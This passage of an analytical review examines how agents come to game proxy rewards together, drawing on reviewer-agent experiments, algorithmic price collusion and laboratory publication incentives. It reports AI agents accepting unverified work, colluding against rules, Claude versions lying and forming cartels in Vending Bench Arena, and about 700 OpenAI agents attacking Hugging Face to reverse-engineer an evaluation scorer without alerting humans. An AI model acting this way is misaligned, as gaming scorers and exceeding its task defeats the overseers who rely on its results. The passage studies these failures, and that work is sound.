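Luo and colleagues call the behaviour collusion and count an episode only if both agents accept. That makes it look like a joint farm. The rewards show that each agent would do the same without the other's cooperation. Both receive the same total, 10 points for each correct verdict, which gives these averages when p is 0.87:

| | Partner accepts | Partner rejects |
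|---|---|---|
| Agent accepts | 17.4 | 10.0 |
| Agent rejects | 10.0 | 2.6 |

An agent gains 7.4 points by accepting, whatever its partner does. Mutual acceptance meets the definition of a strict joint farming equilibrium, since an agent that stopped alone would lose reward. But an agent would also gain by being the first to accept, so there is no threshold of partner acceptance below which honest reviewing earns more. A reviewer would therefore end up accepting even if its partner never learned.

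The partner's accuracy matters because it sets p. Even when both agents accept each other's work, the agent still has a reason to be accurate, because a partner that always accepts is right only when the agent's work is correct, and the agent shares the points for that verdict.

An experiment with mixed pairs supports this reading. Untrained agents accepted without evidence in 72.5 percent of verdicts when paired with each other, and in 69.0 percent when paired with a trained agent that nearly always rejected. This difference is small enough to be chance. A trained agent also kept rejecting when paired with an untrained one, and accepted without the log in only 8.5 percent of its verdicts.

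Incentives may not fully explain why acceptance lasts. Luo and colleagues cite work by Joshua Cahyono in which agents kept accepting unverified work after researchers removed the incentive and replaced the partner. Since an equilibrium can't explain that, the cause could be a habit preserved in the agents' memory.

*Alignment Tipping Process* (Han, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) found such a habit in agents working alone. A small model trained to use a coding tool first solved easy problems that didn't need it. With five of these in its history, its use of the tool on hard problems fell from 57.3 to 17.2 percent and its accuracy from 59.2 to 45.2 percent. Under the experiment's payoffs, the model lost more from wrong answers than it saved by avoiding the tool, so the drift was a mistake rather than reward farming.

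### When breaking a rule takes company

In another experiment by Han and colleagues, an agent's gain did depend on what the others chose. Eight agents decided at the same time whether to collude, which broke the rule they were supposed to follow. If enough of them colluded, each colluder's capital grew by 20 percent, and if too few did, it shrank by 20 percent. Agents that didn't collude kept what they had. After each round, every agent saw what all the others had done.

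With these payoffs, colluding is worthwhile in a single round if the chance of success is above one half. That gives a tipping point for each version of the game, assuming the other seven agents decide independently:

| Colluders needed | Colluding pays if each other agent colludes with probability above | Collusion over three rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9% | Rose |
| 4 | 36% | Rose |
| 6 | 64% | Fell |
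| 8 | 91% | Fell |

When success required six or eight colluders, collusion often fell almost to zero. Everyone colluding was a strict equilibrium in all four versions, but the agents reached it or moved towards it only where the tipping point was low. Invasion thresholds predict this pattern.

Training the agents against collusion made them collude less at first but didn't change the payoffs. In the version that required four colluders, the original model initially colluded 76.8 percent of the time. Two kinds of training reduced this initial rate to 57.1 and 35.7 percent, but collusion then rose again. The lower rate is very close to the tipping point, so chance could easily push a group over it. In one such group, five agents colluded in the first round, seven in the second and all eight in the third. Some of the agents that joined later had noted the earlier successes in their reasoning.

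Three rounds with one small model can't show whether the agents would stay in either state. The original model was also far above the tipping point before it had any experience, so its high rate of collusion mostly reflected its starting disposition rather than learning from the group.

Han and colleagues also had two sides bargain over a number, one assigned to raise it and the other to lower it. An agent got positive feedback when the number moved in the direction it had proposed. When one agent faced seven, it could therefore get better feedback by joining the majority than by doing its job, much as a reviewer can when rewarded for agreement. Agents abandoned their roles most often in these lopsided groups. They don't always give in to a majority, though, since a model trained to keep to its role did so fairly consistently over six rounds.

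### Conventions and committed minorities

A few agents that refuse to follow a group's settled behaviour may be able to change it. Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) studied this with a naming game in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*. In each step, two agents from a group of 24 each chose a name from a list of ten. They gained points if their names matched and lost points if they didn't. Each agent remembered only its last five meetings and didn't know it belonged to a group.

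The agents in each group nevertheless ended up using the same name. Groups built on three of the four models did so within about 15 rounds, and groups of 200 also reached agreement. Once a name had taken over, the agents kept using it indefinitely. Some names won more often than others even when single agents, tested before they had any memory, showed no preference, so testing agents one at a time would not have revealed which name a group was likely to adopt.

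The researchers then added committed agents that always used a different name. The whole group switched to that name once the number of committed agents passed a critical level, but smaller numbers had only a limited effect. Overturning a name that groups tended to favour took a larger minority than overturning a less popular one. The critical share is between 10 and 40 percent in theoretical models, and was about 25 percent in a controlled experiment with people.

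The critical share can be well below half because agents judge from a few recent meetings. Suppose each agent in a large population uses whichever of two names was more common in its last five meetings. If 20 percent of agents are committed to the rival name, about 6 percent of the others will by chance have met it at least three times. They switch, which makes the rival name more common and leads others to switch. In this simple model, a committed minority of about 17 percent can convert all the others.

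By the same reasoning, the agreement reward makes honest reviewing much easier to overturn than farming. Suppose reviewers can see whether each partner read the document, and choose the best response to their last five partners. Two farmers among the five are enough to make farming the best response, so a farming reviewer returns to work only after meeting at least four workers. Honest reviewing would then be overturned if about 3 percent of reviewers were committed farmers, but overturning farming would take about 40 percent committed workers.

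Critics have suggested that the models in the naming game may only be reproducing patterns from their training data. *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025) answers that this overlooks the group-level results, including the tipping points. Even if the reply is right, the experiment shows only how a group of language models can leave a shared convention. Every name in the game was equally good, so there was no intended task for the convention to replace.

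Real groups may also be less stable than the groups in these models. *The emergence of consensus*, a review of the wider research, notes that most models treat consensus as permanent once a group reaches it, whereas social attitudes sometimes shift quickly after small shocks.

A designer who wanted to use committed agents against reward farming would have to protect them from selection on the proxy reward, because any process that keeps the highest-scoring agents would soon remove an honest reviewer surrounded by farmers. Committed agents also help only if other agents gain by matching them. In the game that Luo and colleagues studied, a partner that almost always rejected had little effect on an untrained agent, because accepting without evidence was still rewarded.

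## Field evidence from markets, science and deployed agents

Sellers in a market and scientists competing for jobs adapt to one another for years, and no experimenter sets their rewards or decides who meets whom. In each case we can ask what the proxy reward is, who adapts, and whether a party is worse off if it abandons the common behaviour while the others keep it.

### Sellers that punish price cuts

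Two sellers of similar goods both earn more if prices are high, but each can gain for a while by undercutting the other. Economists call it collusion when sellers keep prices high by punishing price cuts. Researchers can rarely tell from observed prices why they are high, so in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) simulated competition between two pricing programs and examined the strategies the programs learned.

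The programs used Q-learning, as the agents in the climbing game did. In each period, each program chose one of 15 prices and could base its choice on the two prices charged in the previous period. Each therefore had to estimate 3,375 values, one for each price after each of the 225 possible pairs of previous prices. Both chose at random at first and explored less over time. They could not communicate, and they had no information about demand at the start.

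The researchers measured the outcome by the average profit gain,

Δ = (π − πN)/(πM − πN).

Here π is the average profit per seller after learning, πN is the profit when both sellers play the single-period equilibrium, and πM is the profit when they price like a monopoly. Δ is 0 under full competition and 1 under perfect collusion. Across a wide range of learning settings, Δ averaged between 0.7 and 0.9.

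To find out what kept prices up, the researchers forced one program to cut its price for a single period, then let both carry on as they had learned. The rival cut its price in response, and in most cases both returned to their earlier prices within five to seven periods. In the simulation, the unit cost is 1, the competitive price is about 1.47 and the monopoly price is about 1.93. If both programs charge 1.78, each earns about 0.32 per period. The cut that most increases a program's immediate profit, to about 1.61, raises it to about 0.36. In the next period both charge about 1.54 and each earns 0.25, so one period of punishment costs the program more than twice what it gained from the cut. Cuts chosen to maximize immediate profit lowered a program's total discounted profit in more than 95 percent of cases.

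A seller that cuts its price alone therefore gains at first and loses later only because its rival has learned to react, whereas a reviewer in the agreement game that stops farming alone loses points at once. Programs without a memory of past prices can't react, and they priced almost competitively, as did programs that gave little weight to future profits.

The punishments also had to be temporary, because both programs were experimenting and sooner or later one would cut its price by chance. Under the grim trigger, a well-known strategy in economic theory that answers any cut with low prices forever, that one cut would have kept both programs at low prices. The programs never learned this strategy. In 92 percent of sessions, the strategies they learned led back to the usual high prices from every possible pair of prices, even if both programs had deviated by chance at once.

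Changes among the sellers had a larger effect:

| Condition | Average profit gain |
|---|---|
| Two sellers | 85% |
| Three sellers | 64% |
| Four sellers | 56% |
| One seller enters and leaves at random | Under 60% |
| Two sellers that give future profits little weight | 16% |
| Trained sellers with a new partner, at first | About 20% |

When a seller came and went, fewer than 10 percent of sessions reached an equilibrium, and undercutting was often profitable. New partners disrupted collusion even more, because each pair had its own way of coordinating. But the incentive to collude remained, and the profit gain soon rose again. The new pairs settled in less than a tenth of the original time, though at a somewhat lower level.

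The simulations are evidence that learning agents can enforce a joint arrangement on each other. They don't show that agents neglect an assigned task, because the sellers learn from profit as their reward, and profit is also their real aim.

### Slow and synchronised learning

Den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel (2022), in *Artificial Collusion*, dispute that the programs reliably learn to collude. They found that in a simpler version with only two prices, many high-price outcomes did not depend on a scheme of reward and punishment. They also showed that strategies without such a scheme can produce the same dip and recovery after a forced price cut.

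For a more direct test than the price pattern, Calvano and colleagues calculated each program's best response to its rival's final strategy. In about half the sessions at their main settings, both programs were playing a best response at the prices they reached, and on average a program fell short of the best response by only 0.2 percent. This is good evidence that a program could gain little by changing its prices against a rival that had stopped learning. It doesn't show whether a firm would want the program in the first place.

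Time is the main difficulty there. At typical settings, learning took about 850,000 periods, which is eight years if prices change every five minutes. The programs also discounted profits by 5 percent per period, so a profit 100 periods ahead counted for less than 1 percent of its value. A firm with those preferences would care almost nothing about profits earned after the programs learned to collude. Calvano and colleagues call the time scale an open issue, but note that profits start to rise well before learning ends and that firms could train programs before using them. Eschenbaum, Mellgren and Zahn, whom den Boer and colleagues cite, found that collusion broke down when programs moved from a training environment to the market.

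The journal version of *Artificial Collusion* adds that both firms must commit to the same algorithm, start it at the same moment, and give it the same settings and list of prices. They must do so even though the first alternative pricing rule the researchers tried outperformed that algorithm. The researchers think this much synchronisation suggests that the firms would need an explicit cartel agreement. Two programs may thus be in equilibrium with each other while the firms that run them are not, because one firm could gain by replacing its program.

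The learning rule also affects prices. Den Boer and colleagues cite work by John Asker, Chaim Fershtman and Ariel Pakes in which programs that also took account of what other prices would have earned ended up with competitive prices. In *Autonomous algorithmic collusion*, Q-learning sellers took turns to set prices. They reached collusive equilibria when they had few prices to choose from. With more prices, they increasingly fell into cycles that still kept prices above the competitive level, so high prices can evidently arise without a stable equilibrium. Den Boer and colleagues accept that someone could build an algorithm that colludes well, but they argue that simple Q-learning is not one.

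### German petrol stations

*Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2020) provides the best-known evidence from a real market. German petrol stations must report their price changes to a public database, and pricing software became widely available to them by 2017. No public record shows which stations bought it, so the researchers inferred adoption from abrupt changes in how often a station changed its price, how large the changes were, and how quickly it responded to rivals. They counted a station as an adopter if at least two of these measures shifted at about the same time.

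In the 2020 working paper, adoption raised profit margins by about 9 percent at stations with local competitors and had no clear effect at stations without any. The most informative comparison was between markets with two stations:

| Stations that adopted | Change in margins |
|---|---|
| One of two | None |
| Both | About 28% higher |

Margins began to rise about a year after both stations had adopted. The 2024 *Journal of Political Economy* version reports the same pattern for markets with two or three stations, where margins rose only if all of them adopted.

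If the software had just been better at judging demand, a lone adopter or a station without rivals should have gained too. The results therefore suggest that the gains came from interaction between the stations, and the delay is consistent with programs that needed time to learn. They also suggest that a station would lose money by dropping the software, since both stations would lose the extra margin if the market returned to its earlier state. But the study measured the effect of adopting the software, and dropping it may not reverse that effect.

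Stations also choose whether to adopt the software, and those that expected higher margins may have been more likely to do so. The study tried to remove this bias by using the decisions of each brand's headquarters to predict adoption at its stations. This reduces bias from local causes, but not from other changes that a brand made at all its stations at the same time. The study also had no access to the software, so it couldn't determine whether the software had learned to punish price cuts, followed rules that a person wrote, or came from a supplier that served both stations.

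### Language models that set prices

Language models can reach high prices much faster than Q-learning programs. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, had agents built on GPT-4 set prices in a simulated market like the one Calvano and colleagues used. The agents were instructed to pursue long-run profit, and nobody told them to collude. Within a few hundred periods they were charging well above the competitive price. Small changes in the wording of the instructions affected how high prices went, and the agents' written plans included concerns about starting a price war.

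This weakens the objection about time, but it also makes the cause harder to identify. A language model has been trained on text about price wars before it sets its first price, so it does not have to learn from its rival that undercutting is dangerous. Both sellers were also usually copies of the same model, which is another form of synchronisation.

A more recent case suggests that earlier training can matter more than the market. *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* (Anderson, 2026) reports that versions of Anthropic's model Claude lied, threatened rivals and formed illegal cartels in Vending Bench Arena, a test in which models run competing vending businesses. Anthropic attributed this to training in business tasks and in resisting hostile agents. When it left that training out for Claude Opus 4.8, the behaviour disappeared. If the test stayed the same, its rewards alone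 do not explain the cartels. Anderson's account is second-hand and gives no figures, so this evidence is preliminary.

### Laboratories selected on publications

In science, the proxy reward can diverge from the task. Universities and funders want true findings, but they often judge researchers by how much they publish. Smaldino and McElreath (2016), in *The Natural Selection of Bad Science*, argue that this practice can spread poor methods even if no scientist sets out to cheat. Laboratories that publish a lot place more of their students in good jobs, and those students take the laboratory's methods with them.

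The paper begins with data on *statistical power*, the probability that a study detects a real effect. Smaldino and McElreath collected 44 reviews of power in the social and behavioural sciences, covering work published between 1960 and 2011. For small effects, power averaged only 24 percent and showed no upward trend, although methodologists had complained about low power since the early 1960s. Advice alone changed little in five decades, but the data don't establish that selection was the reason, since researchers may also have lacked money for larger samples or misunderstood the statistics.

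The model shows how selection could have this effect. It contains 100 laboratories, and each puts some amount of effort *e* into every study. More effort means fewer false positives but also fewer studies. With power *W*, the rate of false positives is

α = W/(1 + (1 − W)e).

A laboratory begins a new study in each period with probability 1 − 0.2 log₁₀ *e*. One in ten of the hypotheses it tests is true, and it can publish only positive results. With power fixed at 80 percent, we can compare the careful laboratories that the model starts with and the most careless ones it allows:

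| | Careful (e = 75) | Careless (e = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| False-positive rate | 5% | 67% |
| Studies per period | 0.63 | 1 |
| Papers per period | 0.08 | 0.68 |
| Share of papers that are false | 36% | 88% |

In the simulation, a careless laboratory publishes almost nine times as much as a careful one. Each round, one laboratory closes, and the most successful of ten chosen at random founds a new one with similar methods. Over time, effort falls towards the minimum, and most published findings are false.

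A careful laboratory publishes the same number of papers however its rivals work, so there is no number of careful laboratories beyond which careful work is secure. The same is true of the farm that gives the same reward whatever others do. A laboratory that stops cutting corners on its own loses out because laboratories compete for a limited number of places. If all of them became careful together, the first to cut corners would again win most of those places.

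In a further version, replication slowed the decline in effort but did not stop it. Laboratories could earn half the credit of a new finding by repeating a published study, and a laboratory whose finding failed to replicate lost as much credit as it would earn from 100 papers.

Such a heavy penalty can fail partly because only the top performer is selected. Suppose a group of ten contains five careful laboratories with 8 papers each and five careless ones with 68 each, and every careless one has an 80 percent chance of losing 100 points to a failed replication. The careless laboratories average −12 points, so carelessness would die out under the replicator equation. But there is a 67 percent chance that at least one careless laboratory avoids the penalty and wins the round. Some forms of population training also copy only the best scorer, so a penalty that makes farming a losing strategy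 on average may not be enough there either.

### Did reforms change practice?

Psychology has since changed some of what it rewards. For a Registered Report, a journal reviews the plan of a study and agrees to publish the study before anyone knows the result. *An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel, Schijen and Lakens, 2021) compared 71 of these reports with 152 ordinary psychology articles. Of the ordinary articles, 96 percent supported their first hypothesis, compared with 44 percent of the Registered Reports. Part of this gap may exist because researchers choose the format for replications or for ideas they doubt, but the gap is so large that publication pressure probably explains a good deal of it.

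Broader measures have also improved. In *One Decade Into the Replication Crisis, How Have Psychological Results Changed?*, Bogdan (2025) examined about 240,000 papers for results that only narrowly reach the usual standard of statistical significance. Their share of all significant results fell from about 32 percent to about 26 percent, roughly the share expected from studies with 80 percent power.

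Some researchers seem to have met the new demands partly by saving effort elsewhere. Sassenberg and Ditrich (2019), in *Research in Social Psychology Changed Between 2011 and 2016*, found that leading journals published studies with larger samples than before, but also more online studies and more self-report questionnaires, which make it easier to collect data from many people. These methods can be sound, so this need not be farming, but it shows why a larger sample, like a longer publication list, is an imperfect proxy for better research.

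These changes came while journals, funders and researchers were responding to the same public criticism, so it is hard to tell how much each reform contributed, or whether old practices would return if the criticism faded.

### Agents under evaluation in July 2026

The clearest recent case among AI agents is the July 2026 attack on the company Hugging Face. About 1,200 OpenAI agents made contact with one another during a cybersecurity evaluation, and about 700 of them joined the attack, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, a report for the evaluation organisation METR (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Their main aim seems to have been to learn how the evaluation's scorer worked so they could pass without doing the assigned tasks.

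A few agents objected. One refused to take part and another limited what it did, but the investigators found none that tried to alert a human. Many others recognised that the attack was outside their task but carried on with it.

The proxy reward was a passing score, and the agents adapted to each other's messages and example, much as coding agents do when they copy programs that passed. This one episode can't establish that they were in a joint farming equilibrium, because it doesn't show what an agent would have earned by abstaining while the others continued. Many of the agents had been given tasks that were impossible to complete honestly, so they may have lost nothing by abstaining. Some also knowingly risked failing their own task to gain information for the group. An agent that cared only about its own score would have had no reason to do that, so individual reward can't fully explain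 the cooperation.

Anderson considers several explanations for why agents joined. They may have followed their peers, since some cited other agents' participation as a reason to continue. But agents were unlikely to discover the group unless they were already looking for a way to cheat, so those who joined may have needed little persuasion. OpenAI also believes that training agents to work under the direction of other agents made them more willing to defer. Any of the three could have produced the rush to join, and all could have operated at once.

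### Changing one party at a time

Field observations involve real money, careers and security systems, and cover far longer periods than most experiments. They can also reveal behaviour that nobody thought to test for. But parties in the field seldom change one at a time. Petrol stations of one brand may adopt software together, psychologists submit to the same journals, and copies of one model share their training. They may behave alike because each would lose by changing alone, they copy one another, they respond to the same outside pressure, or they were alike from the start.

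To separate these causes, someone has to change one party and hold the others fixed. This may be possible for pricing software. Calvano and colleagues suggest that competition authorities could obtain the programs firms use and test them in a simulated copy of the industry. An authority could then force one program to cut its price, as the researchers did, and see whether the other retaliates. It could also replace one program with a different one, which would show whether a firm gains by leaving the arrangement on its own. For agents under evaluation, a similar test would repeat the same tasks with some agents cut off from the group and others surrounded by peers that refuse to join in.
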